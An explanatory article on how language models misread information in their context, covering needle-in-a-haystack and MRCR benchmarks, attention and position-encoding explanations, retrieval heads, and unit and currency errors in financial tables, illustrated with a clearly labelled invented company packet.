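# How language models misread and misuse the information in their context

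## How a model uses its context, and where that can fail

A language model makes a context error when it gives a wrong answer even though the text it received contained the information needed for the right one, or when it makes a false statement about what that text contains. For example, it may summarise a contract and miss the clause that matters, or report a price in the wrong currency when the column heading gives the right one. These errors differ from the more familiar case in which a model lacks the information and makes up an answer.

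A language model writes text one token at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. To answer a question, the model draws on its learned knowledge, which it absorbed in training, and on its context. Learned knowledge ends at a fixed date. For example, OpenAI's data sheet *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 for one of the company's 2026 models. The context is everything the model receives for one answer: instructions, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the earlier messages of the conversation. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, likens the context to a "working memory", as distinct from the text used in training.

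The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and the newest Claude models have one of a million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. The model's output also counts towards the limit. But accuracy falls as the window fills, an effect developers call context rot.

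Attention links one part of the context to another. To compute the next token, the model gives each earlier token a weight and draws most on the tokens with the highest weights. In a text of n tokens, the number of pairs to relate grows with n². Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives this as one reason that models perform worse in long contexts. Another is that models see more short texts than long ones in training.

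Many archives are too large for any context window, so developers add a search step, called retrieval, before the model answers. Software cuts the documents into chunks, compares them with the question and places the best few matches in the context. OpenAI's documentation for a file search tool lists default chunks of 800 tokens and a maximum of 20 chunks. With those settings, the model receives at most 16,000 tokens, or around 40 pages, however large the archive is. Agents, which are models that use tools in a loop, can also fetch text while they work. For example, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code keeps file paths and opens a file when the task requires it.

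### An invented packet

Four invented documents make the different errors easier to compare. The company, Orrin Valves, and its staff do not exist.

- A table from Orrin's 2025 annual report, headed "€ thousands", with revenue of 48,200 and operating profit of 5,100. A footnote defines operating profit as profit before restructuring costs.
- A broker's note, written in dollars, with a revenue forecast of $56 million for 2026.
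- The transcript of a meeting with two speakers. Adler, the finance director, expects sales to grow. Brandt, the head of sales, warns that the largest customer may leave.
- A correction, which Orrin issued a month after the report: operating profit was 4,700, not 5,100.

### What counts as a context error

Suppose a user asks for Orrin's revenue and the model replies "€48,200". This is a context error because the context included the heading "€ thousands", which gave the model the information it needed to answer €48.2 million.

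If the search step had never supplied the table, the fault would have been a retrieval failure. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) report a typical retrieval failure in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their software had cut a document just after the sentence in which a travel company introduced an online booking platform. The model received only the continuation, about "this user-friendly platform", and reasonably replied, given that text, that the context did not specify the platform.

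The effect is more pronounced when a model is told to rely only on its context. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model given no documents correctly said that the American football player Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers. When it was given retrieved passages that didn't address the question and told to answer only from them, it replied "Not enough information". Given true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

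Telling a retrieval failure from a context error requires checking what reached the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes attributing a wrong answer to retrieval if the supplied passages lacked the information needed, even if the answer was faithful to them. If the passages contained that information but the answer departed from them, the error is the model's. On 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, this rule identified the planted cause 91 percent of the time. Causes are harder to identify in real systems. Leung and colleagues built an automatic classifier that chose among four stages of the system, and it agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage in only 57.8 percent of cases.

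Their counts still show roughly how often the model itself is at fault. The classifier attributed 272 of 832 wrong answers, about a third, to the model rather than to chunking, search or ranking; the annotators, on a sample of 377, attributed about a quarter to it. The model's most common error by far was misusing or misrepresenting the supplied text. When the researchers improved the chunking and passed more chunks to the model, wrong answers fell to 534, but the number the classifier attributed to the model rose slightly, to 288. Better retrieval therefore reduces retrieval failures but leaves most of the model's own errors, and it may even add some. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the right passage reached the context more often as the number of chunks grew, but answers were best at a moderate number and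 got worse beyond it.

Arithmetic errors are different from context errors. A model that takes the correct profit and revenue from the Orrin packet, 4,700 and 48,200, but calculates the margin as 8.9 percent instead of 9.8 has read the context correctly. The two kinds of error can be confused, however. Leung and colleagues classify one answer about a company's reduction in liabilities as a "numerical error". The answer gave $50 million instead of $30 million because the model had added two numbers from the context. The addition may well have been correct, but the two numbers did not belong together, so this was a context error.

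If a user wants Orrin's revenue and the model correctly gives Orrin's profit instead, that is an intent error, not a context error. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, likewise distinguishes between departures from the instruction and contradictions of the supplied text.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied material, whether or not that material is true. According to *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), an answer can be unfaithful by contradicting the material, ignoring it or inventing things about it. Factuality is agreement with the world. Answers are often both faithful and factual, or neither. In an example from Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary claims that the regulator rejected it,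 so the summary is both unfaithful and false.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on a personal website about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists. It ranked Germain first in a South Dakota contest that never happened. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. The systems' mistake was relying on the page at all. It was not a context error, because they correctly reported what the page contained.

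An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence news summaries by the models of that time and found that more than 70 percent distorted the article or added something to it. Over 90 percent of the additions were wrong. The rest happened to be right, but they are still errors for a reader who wants to know what is in the article.

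A model can answer correctly from learned knowledge, so a right answer is weak evidence that it used its context. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that both score 0.60 when given documents. Without the documents, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so most of the second system's success comes from learned knowledge.

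### The five steps of using a context

To answer correctly from its context, a model has to find the relevant passage, read it as its author intended, keep track of how its parts go together, reconcile it with other passages and with learned knowledge, and use the result in the answer. These steps need not be separate stages inside the model. Xia lists similar failures: a model may miss evidence, select only part of it, pick distractors, combine several passages incompletely, or draw the wrong answer from the right evidence.

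The simplest failure in finding information is overlooking a passage. For example, a user asks what could hurt Orrin's sales, and the model misses Brandt's warning far down the transcript and replies that the packet mentions no risk. A distractor, text that resembles the needed passage but does not answer the question, can cause the same failure. The model can also make the opposite mistake and report information that is not there, such as describing Orrin's cash flow statement when nobody supplied one. Leung and colleagues record a milder case. A user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, and the system replied that it had raised nothing. The documents covered 2018 but contained no information about fundraising.

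A model can misread a document by ignoring its definitions. The footnote to Orrin's table defines operating profit as profit before restructuring costs. A model that uses the term's usual meaning instead will tell the user that the company has already deducted those costs. The number in the answer may still be correct, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

Binding links an item to what belongs to it, such as a number to its unit or a statement to its speaker. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models use binding to answer questions like "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie." They ran a model on two such texts, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked which word came out. The model mixed three methods. It can go by position, taking the name from the second pair because "pie" is in the second pair.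 It can also look up the name bound to "pie", or follow a direct pointer to the answer.

Position is reliable only in short lists. When the researchers gave a small Gemma model twenty groups of items, position governed the output at both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of the behaviour in the middle, where stray outputs tended to come from neighbouring groups. A financial table is a similar kind of list, but these percentages can't be assumed to hold for today's strongest systems, because the researchers tested only open models of at most 72 billion parameters and mostly used simple template texts.

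A model could make several binding errors with the Orrin packet. It could make a scale error by dropping "thousands" and giving a figure as "€48,200". It could report that the broker expects growth of 16 percent, which compares 48.2 million euros with 56 million dollars as if they were in the same currency. It could also attribute Brandt's warning about the largest customer to Adler.

Passages can also conflict with one another or with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes both conflicts from contradictions within the learned knowledge itself. In the packet, operating profit is 5,100 in the table and 4,700 in the correction. If a model combines the records incorrectly, it divides the outdated 5,100 by revenue and reports a margin of 10.6 percent.

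Whether a model follows its context or its learned knowledge when the two conflict depends heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two results that look incompatible. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their learned answer 47 percent of the time after the researchers swapped a name in the passage, whereas Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed fluent counter-evidence 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Following the context can also be a mistake. In work by Sun and colleagues that the paper cites, GPT-5.2's score on questions that called for learned knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the context contained plausible text contradicting that knowledge.

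It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that such conflicts are rare in the text that real searches return, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given. Augenstein's group also found that supplied text influences models less on facts that change over time than on facts that never change. This is unfortunate because changing facts are the ones for which people most need to supply documents.

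A model can find and understand the evidence and still make mistakes when it writes the answer. For example, it may give the broker's $56 million forecast correctly but wrongly cite the annual report as the source. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced the flow of information inside models and found that, when the relevant evidence was available, right answers drew on it in a deeper and more distributed way, guided by the question, while wrong answers took a shallow route through the context.

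A single wrong answer rarely shows which step failed. If the model gives Orrin's operating profit as €5.1 million, it may have overlooked the correction, or it may have found it but not understood that it replaces the figure in the table. To find out which, a tester can borrow a step from Xia's method and give the model only the evidence it needs, which here is the table and the correction. If the model now answers €4.7 million, it probably had trouble finding the correction among the other documents. If it still answers €5.1 million, it more likely had trouble reconciling the correction with the table.

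## Overlooking a relevant passage in a long document

A model has overlooked a relevant passage if it misses Brandt's warning when a user asks what could hurt Orrin's sales. To learn how often models make this mistake, and why, researchers hide a fact in a long text and ask a model about it. Then they change one thing at a time, such as the position of the fact, the length of the text or the wording of the question. Models have become much better at this task since 2023, and researchers have kept making it harder.

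### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind. The experiment used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. With each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one contained the answer, and the rest were distractors that a search program had picked because they looked relevant. The researchers moved the answer passage to different positions in the list and counted a reply as right if it contained an accepted answer.

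With 20 passages, three of the models gave right answers at these rates, in percent:

| Position of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| No passages at all | 56.1 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Answer passage alone | 88.3 | 76.1 | 83.4 |

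GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, was most accurate when the passage containing the answer came first, less accurate when it came last, and least accurate when it came in the middle, so its accuracy plotted against position forms a U. When that passage was tenth, the model did slightly worse than when it was given no passages and had to rely on what it had learned in training. The U was much shallower for Claude-1.3, with a difference of about four percentage points between its best and worst positions.

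Further runs excluded some simple explanations for the U-shaped curve. The curve remained when the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random, which excluded the possibility that models had learned to trust the top of a list because search engines put the best results first. It also remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, which are easier to tell from the answer. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the context window did no better on the same lists.

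Twenty passages came to only about 3,000 tokens, or seven to eight pages. So the experiment showed that a model could fail to use a passage a few pages away, but its percentages come from weak models reading texts that would now count as short.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

Also in 2023, Greg Kamradt published a simpler test, which became known as the needle in a haystack. He inserted one sentence, the needle, into a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The needle named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out as the best thing to do in San Francisco. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was, and repeated the test with the needle at different depths in texts of different lengths.

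Models soon scored close to 100 percent. But the question and the needle share a string of words that occurs nowhere else in the essays, so a model can find the needle by matching those words, much as a word processor's search box does.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find a relevant sentence that shares few words with the question. In one example, the sentence states that a character called Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to recall that the museum is in Helsinki and connect the sentence to the question. Of 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, most did well when the whole text was shorter than 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half of their short-text result. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 to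 69.7 percent.

Models still found the needle easily in the long texts when the question named the landmark itself. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword. Both results suggest that the models relied heavily on matching words.

By one count, 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge as well as reading, so a model may fail because it doesn't know where the museum is. But the same models answered the same questions in short texts, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the decline in longer ones. More likely, a connection the model can make easily on one page is too weak to stand out in a hundred pages.

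This matters for ordinary documents because people rarely know the wording of the passage they need. For example, someone who asks "what could hurt sales?" may need the passage that says "the largest customer may leave", which has no words in common with the question.

### Near-identical passages

Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR), a harder test from Google, hides the needle among passages that look almost exactly like it. OpenAI published an open version. The context is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short texts, such as a riddle about cars, a formal letter about erasers, or a scene about readings. Some requests recur word for word, and each time the model in the conversation writes something different. At the end, the user asks for one of these texts by number.

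In an example from *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), the model has to output the characters "dejbsyVpvK" followed by the sixth riddle about cars. The riddles about cars all match the description equally well, so the model has to find every one and keep track of their order.

A program does the scoring. If the reply lacks the required characters at the start, it scores 0. Otherwise the program compares the reply with the right text and computes

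similarity = 2M / T,

where M is the number of characters in the stretches that match and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. If both have 300 characters and 60 of them match, the score is 120/600, or 0.2. Two riddles about cars are bound to have some phrases in common, so a model that returns the wrong riddle still earns a little. An average score of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were right. The true share could be lower.

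In September 2025, Mai and Attia published results for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. The best model, Palmyra X5, scored 0.256, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.214. But GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 at a similar length on questions whose answer was in a single passage among many unrelated ones, so most of the difficulty came from having to distinguish near-identical alternatives and count.

### Following links through a list

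In GraphWalks, another of OpenAI's tests, the model receives a long list of links between items and has to follow them outwards from a starting item, so it has to find several links rather than a single needle. For example, if the list is A→C, B→D, A→E, C→B, E→F and the model starts from A, the first step leads to C and E, the second to B and F, and the third to D. In the real test, the items have meaningless names made of digits and letters, so the model can't guess a link.

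Mai and Attia point out that reading the list once from start to finish isn't enough. In the example, B→D comes before C→B, so a reader passes the link from B before learning that B matters. Overlooking a link also does more damage than overlooking a needle, because the model can't reach anything later in the chain.

A low GraphWalks score is hard to interpret because a longer list has more links to follow as well as more text to search, and a model can find all the links but combine them wrongly. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a web page that collects published scores, gives Claude Mythos Preview 80.0 percent on lists longer than 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 61.5 percent and GPT-5.5 45.4 percent. All three are older than the models with the best needle scores.

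### More text, lower accuracy

To measure the effect of length, researchers need to keep the question equally difficult as the text grows. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding that models do badly with long contexts, because its customers use search to keep contexts short, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

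The researchers used two haystacks, one made of Graham's essays and the other of scientific papers. For each topic, they wrote eight needles, some worded more like the question than others. They placed each needle at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths, and a model graded the answers. The experiments took 194,480 model calls in total.

Accuracy fell as the texts grew longer, and it fell faster when the needle, the passage containing the answer, was less similar to the question. In short texts, the better models answered even the questions with less similar needles, so those questions were not too hard in themselves. Oddly, models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays, which broke the essays' logical flow.

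Adding a single distractor lowered accuracy further, adding four lowered it more, and the effect grew with the length of the input. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice instead, and another gave a classmate's advice that the narrator no longer believed in. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer with confidence. Replying that there is no answer is usually less harmful to the user, but the model has still overlooked the passage.

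The position of the needle made no notable difference in this study. Liu and colleagues used older models and surrounded the answer with passages on the same subject, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it does show that the U-shaped curve is not a general law. Modarressi and colleagues found that when one association linked the needle to the question, models at 32,000 tokens still did worse with the needle in the middle. When the question required two associations, for example from a museum to its city and from the city to its region, accuracy depended more on the length of the text than on the needle's position. Moving an important document to the top of the context may therefore help, but it can't be relied on.

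### Length without distraction

Longer texts usually contain more material that can mislead a model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of misleading material. They started with short problems that models usually solve, such as school mathematics, exam questions and programming tasks, and added an easy task of their own that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of Graham's essays between the two.

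In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 970 of 1,000 exam questions, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2 percent.

Three further versions removed possible causes one by one:

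- The researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, which carry almost no information. Accuracy still dropped at 30,000 tokens, by at least 7 percent on every task for both open models.
- They moved the evidence to the end, directly before the question, and put the blank spaces in front. Llama still lost up to 20 percent and the other open model, Mistral-7B, up to 17.
- They blocked attention to the added tokens entirely, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The only difference from the short problem was the distance between them. Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell from 97 to 47 percent.

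In one failure, the problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 blank spaces and a question asking for x3. The model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not find x3.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to look it up while solving a problem, so the recitation runs don't prove that retrieval was perfect during the actual tasks. The researchers also ran this check only on the two small open models, because the commercial ones sometimes refused to recite. The commercial models lost less in the runs with blank spaces. GPT-4o made no errors on the sums at any length and lost 7 points on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the same mathematics problems. Length alone clearly harmed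 small models in 2025, but for large models the harm depended on the task.

### Why models miss passages

Attention offers the simplest explanation. A model contains many attention heads, each of which weighs the earlier tokens in its own way. A head gives each token a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token i among n tokens is

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)).

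Every added token increases the softmax denominator, which reduces the attention weight on the others. Suppose that the relevant token has a score of 8 and all others have a score of 0. The relevant token gets 75 percent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 3 percent among 100,000, and 0.3 percent among a million. To keep its 75 percent share among a million, its score would have to rise by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Real attention heads are more varied than this, and training can make their scores much sharper.

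The same formula explains why shared words help so much. A needle that repeats the words of the question can get a very high score and stand out in a text of any length. A needle that names a museum and only suggests the city gets a lower score, which is enough to stand out on one page but not in a book. Modarressi and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Near-identical passages cause a different problem. If eight riddles about cars all have the same score, they get equal weight, and the model needs some other way to pick out the sixth.

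Weaker attention can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the added tokens, so they couldn't draw attention away from the rest. The added tokens still increased the distance between the other tokens. Attention doesn't account for word order by itself, so developers add information about each token's position. Many models, including Llama and Mistral, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that grows with its position. The attention score between two tokens therefore depends partly on how far apart they are. Models see few very long distances in training and may handle them badly.

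Experiments that change the encoding support this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared several such changes on NoLiMa.

The best method adjusts the position encoding to the question. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 36.7 to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 percent at 32,000 tokens. So position encoding is part of the problem, but even with this method, accuracy fell by almost half from the shorter length to the longer one.

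Distance isn't the whole explanation either. Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues kept the distance short by putting the evidence directly before the question. Together, the two results suggest that spread-out attention and unfamiliar distances each reduce accuracy somewhat.

The position of the question also matters, because most language models read from left to right and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the question comes after the documents, it can't affect how the model processes them. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of 300 pairs of random codes and asking for the partner of a given code. When the given code appeared only after the list, the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger window got as few as 45.6 percent right, depending on where the pair was in the list. When the code appeared both before and after the list, the model got all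 of them right. But repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, where the model had to understand the text rather than just match a code.

Order can also matter within a single sentence. Modarressi and colleagues found that "Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum" was easier for models than a version that mentions the museum before Yuki. They suggest the likely reason is that the model's internal representation of "museum" can include Yuki only if the name comes first.

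Training may be part of the reason models miss information in the middle of a long context. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that models never learn that any position can hold crucial information. To teach this, the researchers trained a Mistral model on questions whose answers depended on short segments, of about 128 tokens, in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model then missed much less information in the middle.

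### The heads that copy

Some attention heads seem to specialise in finding passages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for these heads with needle tests. Each time a model wrote a token from the needle, they counted it as copied by any head that gave the most attention to that same token inside the needle. A head's score was the share of the needle's tokens it copied, averaged over about 600 tests per model. They called heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads, and only 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified.

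Next, they switched off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, and every model they tested scored below 50 on the needle test. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm. With some retrieval heads off, a model's answer included the sandwich but omitted Dolores Park, and with all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent answer but not the one in the text. Switching off retrieval heads also lowered a Mistral model's scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 percent.

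Models also failed with all their heads intact. Sometimes the heads were active but focused on the wrong passage, which fits a model misled by a distractor. In other cases, when the model made something up, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the context, which carries little information. This fits a model that finds nothing relevant and guesses.

These experiments show that retrieval heads cause models to find needles, but not that the same heads find everything else. Retrieval heads are defined only by word-for-word copying, so the definition misses any head that finds a passage by its meaning, as NoLiMa requires. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which looks for ways to improve retrieval heads, still detects them by their copying.

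### What helps

Supplying less text is the most direct remedy. When Liu and colleagues used a search program to choose the passages, increasing the number from 20 to 50 improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. They suggested putting the most relevant passages first and shortening the list.

A model can also shorten its own context. Du and colleagues asked models to copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only that evidence and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays inserted in the middle, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard test of question answering over many documents. If the model leaves out a passage when it copies the evidence, it can't recover that passage in the second step.

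Agents face the same problem when their work outgrows the context window. Many replace earlier text with a summary, which can leave out a detail that later matters. OpenAI has introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its programming agent, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. The model can then look up a requirement missing from its notes, but it still has to recognise the need to search.

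### Where things stand

The newest models have nearly solved the needle tests that defeated those of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported these scores on the second version of MRCR with eight near-identical requests, in percent:

| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8 | 96.3 |

A year earlier, the best score in Mai and Attia's comparison was 0.256 on conversations of at most 128,000 tokens. The test versions differ, so the gap measures progress only roughly, but it is far too large for that difference alone to explain. OpenAI reports the best results at any effort setting, so users who choose a faster setting may get lower accuracy.

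A score near 100 percent shows that a model can find a passage among close copies in a text of over a thousand pages, keep count of the copies and reproduce the right one. Such a model is unlikely to miss Brandt's warning if the user asks what Brandt said about the largest customer. The score is weaker evidence of how well the model will answer a question such as "what could hurt sales?", which doesn't describe the passage and may have several answers in different places.

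*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) questions whether needle tests represent ordinary reading. The needle contains all the evidence a model needs, and it is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to spot. MRCR removes the second weakness but not the first. *One Thousand and One Pairs* instead has people who have read a recent novel write pairs of similar statements about it, one true and one false. A model may need to use much more of the book than one sentence to tell which is true.

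Needle scores can also understate how well a model uses a long document. In Mai and Attia's comparison, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.214 on MRCR, correctly answered 97 percent of multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels. Clues to a plot appear throughout a book, so a model that misses one passage can often find the answer in another. The model may also have known some of the novels from training, even though the characters' names had been changed for the test.

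A right answer on a needle test also doesn't prove that the model found the needle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models have to cite the needle as well as answer the question, in texts of up to a million characters. Some versions add a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which makes it harder to answer without reading the text.

Tasks that require a model to check an entire text remain harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models long lists of words and asked them to find a run of consecutive words that met certain conditions, such as being in alphabetical order. Some lists were random strings and others came from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but their accuracy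 fell sharply on harder versions, for example when the list also contained runs with just two words out of order.

In one comparison, the researchers asked for all the runs that met the conditions instead of any one of them, and changed nothing else. The list still contained just one such run, so the right answer was the same, but most models became much less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 improved. Searching for alphabetical runs is an artificial task, and a limit of 16,000 tokens on each reply may have made it harder for some models to check the list word by word. But people do ask whether any contract in a folder lets a customer cancel early, and a model can only reliably answer no if it has overlooked nothing.

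## Confusing units, scale and currency in financial reports

A number in a financial table means little by itself. The revenue cell in Orrin's annual report contains only "48,200". The heading above the table gives the scale (thousands) and the currency (euros), the row label identifies the number as revenue, and the report's title gives the year. To answer a question about revenue, a model has to combine the number with all of this information. If it misses any part, the answer is wrong even though the digits are right.

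Matching a number to its unit is hard for several reasons. A model usually receives a table as text, one row after another, so the text around a number is mostly other numbers. The heading that gives the unit may be hundreds of tokens away, and some filings state the unit only in a footnote or on another page. A question such as "What was Orrin's revenue?" also shares a word with the row label but none with "€ thousands", so a model that relies on matching words will find the cell more easily than the heading.

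If software splits a long table into chunks, only the first chunk may include the heading "€ thousands". Losing the heading this way is a retrieval failure, but a model that receives only a later chunk should still mark the unit as unknown.

### Identifying an error by its size

You can often identify the error by dividing the wrong answer by the correct one. The examples below use an exchange rate of $1.10 per euro, which makes Orrin's revenue $53.0 million. The margin uses the corrected profit of 4,700.

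| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Wrong ÷ correct | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| €48.2 million | €48,200 | 0.001 | The model dropped "thousands" |
| €48.2 million | €48.2 billion | 1,000 | It read thousands as millions |
| $53.0 million | $48.2 million | 0.91 | It changed the currency sign without converting |
| $53.0 million | $43.8 million | 0.83 | It divided by the exchange rate instead of multiplying |
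| 9.8 percent | 0.098 percent | 0.01 | It took a fraction for a percentage |

If the model's answer is divided by the correct one, a scale error gives a power of ten, and a currency error gives a number based on the exchange rate. At a rate of 1.10, for example, that number could be 0.91 (1/1.10) or 0.83 (1/1.10²). A lost minus sign gives −1. This error is easy to make because accountants often write negative numbers in parentheses.

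The largest errors are often the least dangerous, because a reader will probably notice that €48,200 is too little annual revenue for a manufacturer. Writing "$48.2 million" instead of €48.2 million looks plausible, since at $1.10 per euro it is only 9 percent too low. It can also do more damage in a later calculation. Comparing the broker's $56 million forecast with the unconverted 48.2 million gives growth of 16 percent, but the forecast is €50.9 million, so growth is only 5.6 percent.

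Models can also misstate changes in percentages. Orrin's correction lowered its operating margin from 10.58 to 9.75 percent, a fall of 0.83 percentage points, or 83 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Relative to the old margin, the fall is 7.8 percent. A model that turns 83 basis points into 83 percent is off by a factor of 100. "The margin fell by 0.83 percent" is harder to catch because the digits are right, but it literally means a fall from 10.58 to only 10.49 percent.

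The ratio of a model's answer to the true figure doesn't identify every error. If a model mistakes a profit margin of 9.8 percent for a profit of €9.8 million, its answer is 2.1 times the true profit, and that ratio doesn't reveal the mistake. A figure from the wrong year can be off by any amount. The digits are a better clue in these cases, because an unconverted answer has the same digits as the right cell, while an answer from the wrong year has the digits of another cell.

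### How often models make these errors

Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hidden tags in these reports, in a format called XBRL, record the value, unit, scale and period of each tagged number, so a program can grade answers about those numbers. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) used the tags to build 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 large companies.

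Nandula tested ten open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each question came with three pages, which for most questions were the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. The model had to return the number, its scale, the page and a word-for-word quotation containing the number. A program then checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the number. For 125 questions, the pages did not include the requested figure, and the right reply was "not found".

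On the other 875 questions, the ten models together gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57 percent had the wrong scale or unit, 30 percent came from another period or column of the right line, and 13 percent were for a different item. So the models had usually found the right line but misread what its number stood for. Scale and unit errors affected about 6 percent of all answers to these questions, and probably more, since some answers that failed a check may also have had the wrong scale.

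Missing unit headings explain few of these errors. Leaving out the 30 questions for which the page with the answer didn't state a unit lowers the share of scale and unit errors only from 57 to 54 percent.

One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended September 30, 2025. The line in the filing contains four numbers, (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145, distinguished only by their column headings. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, quoted the line correctly but answered −2,874 million instead of 3,145 million.

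Qwen3.5-9B gave 36 wrong answers that passed the checks, and Phi-4, a larger but older model, gave 151. The breakdown by type of error is less certain than these totals, because a program sorted the errors by fixed rules and Nandula didn't do the planned manual review of the sorting.

### Fin-RATE: comparing companies and years

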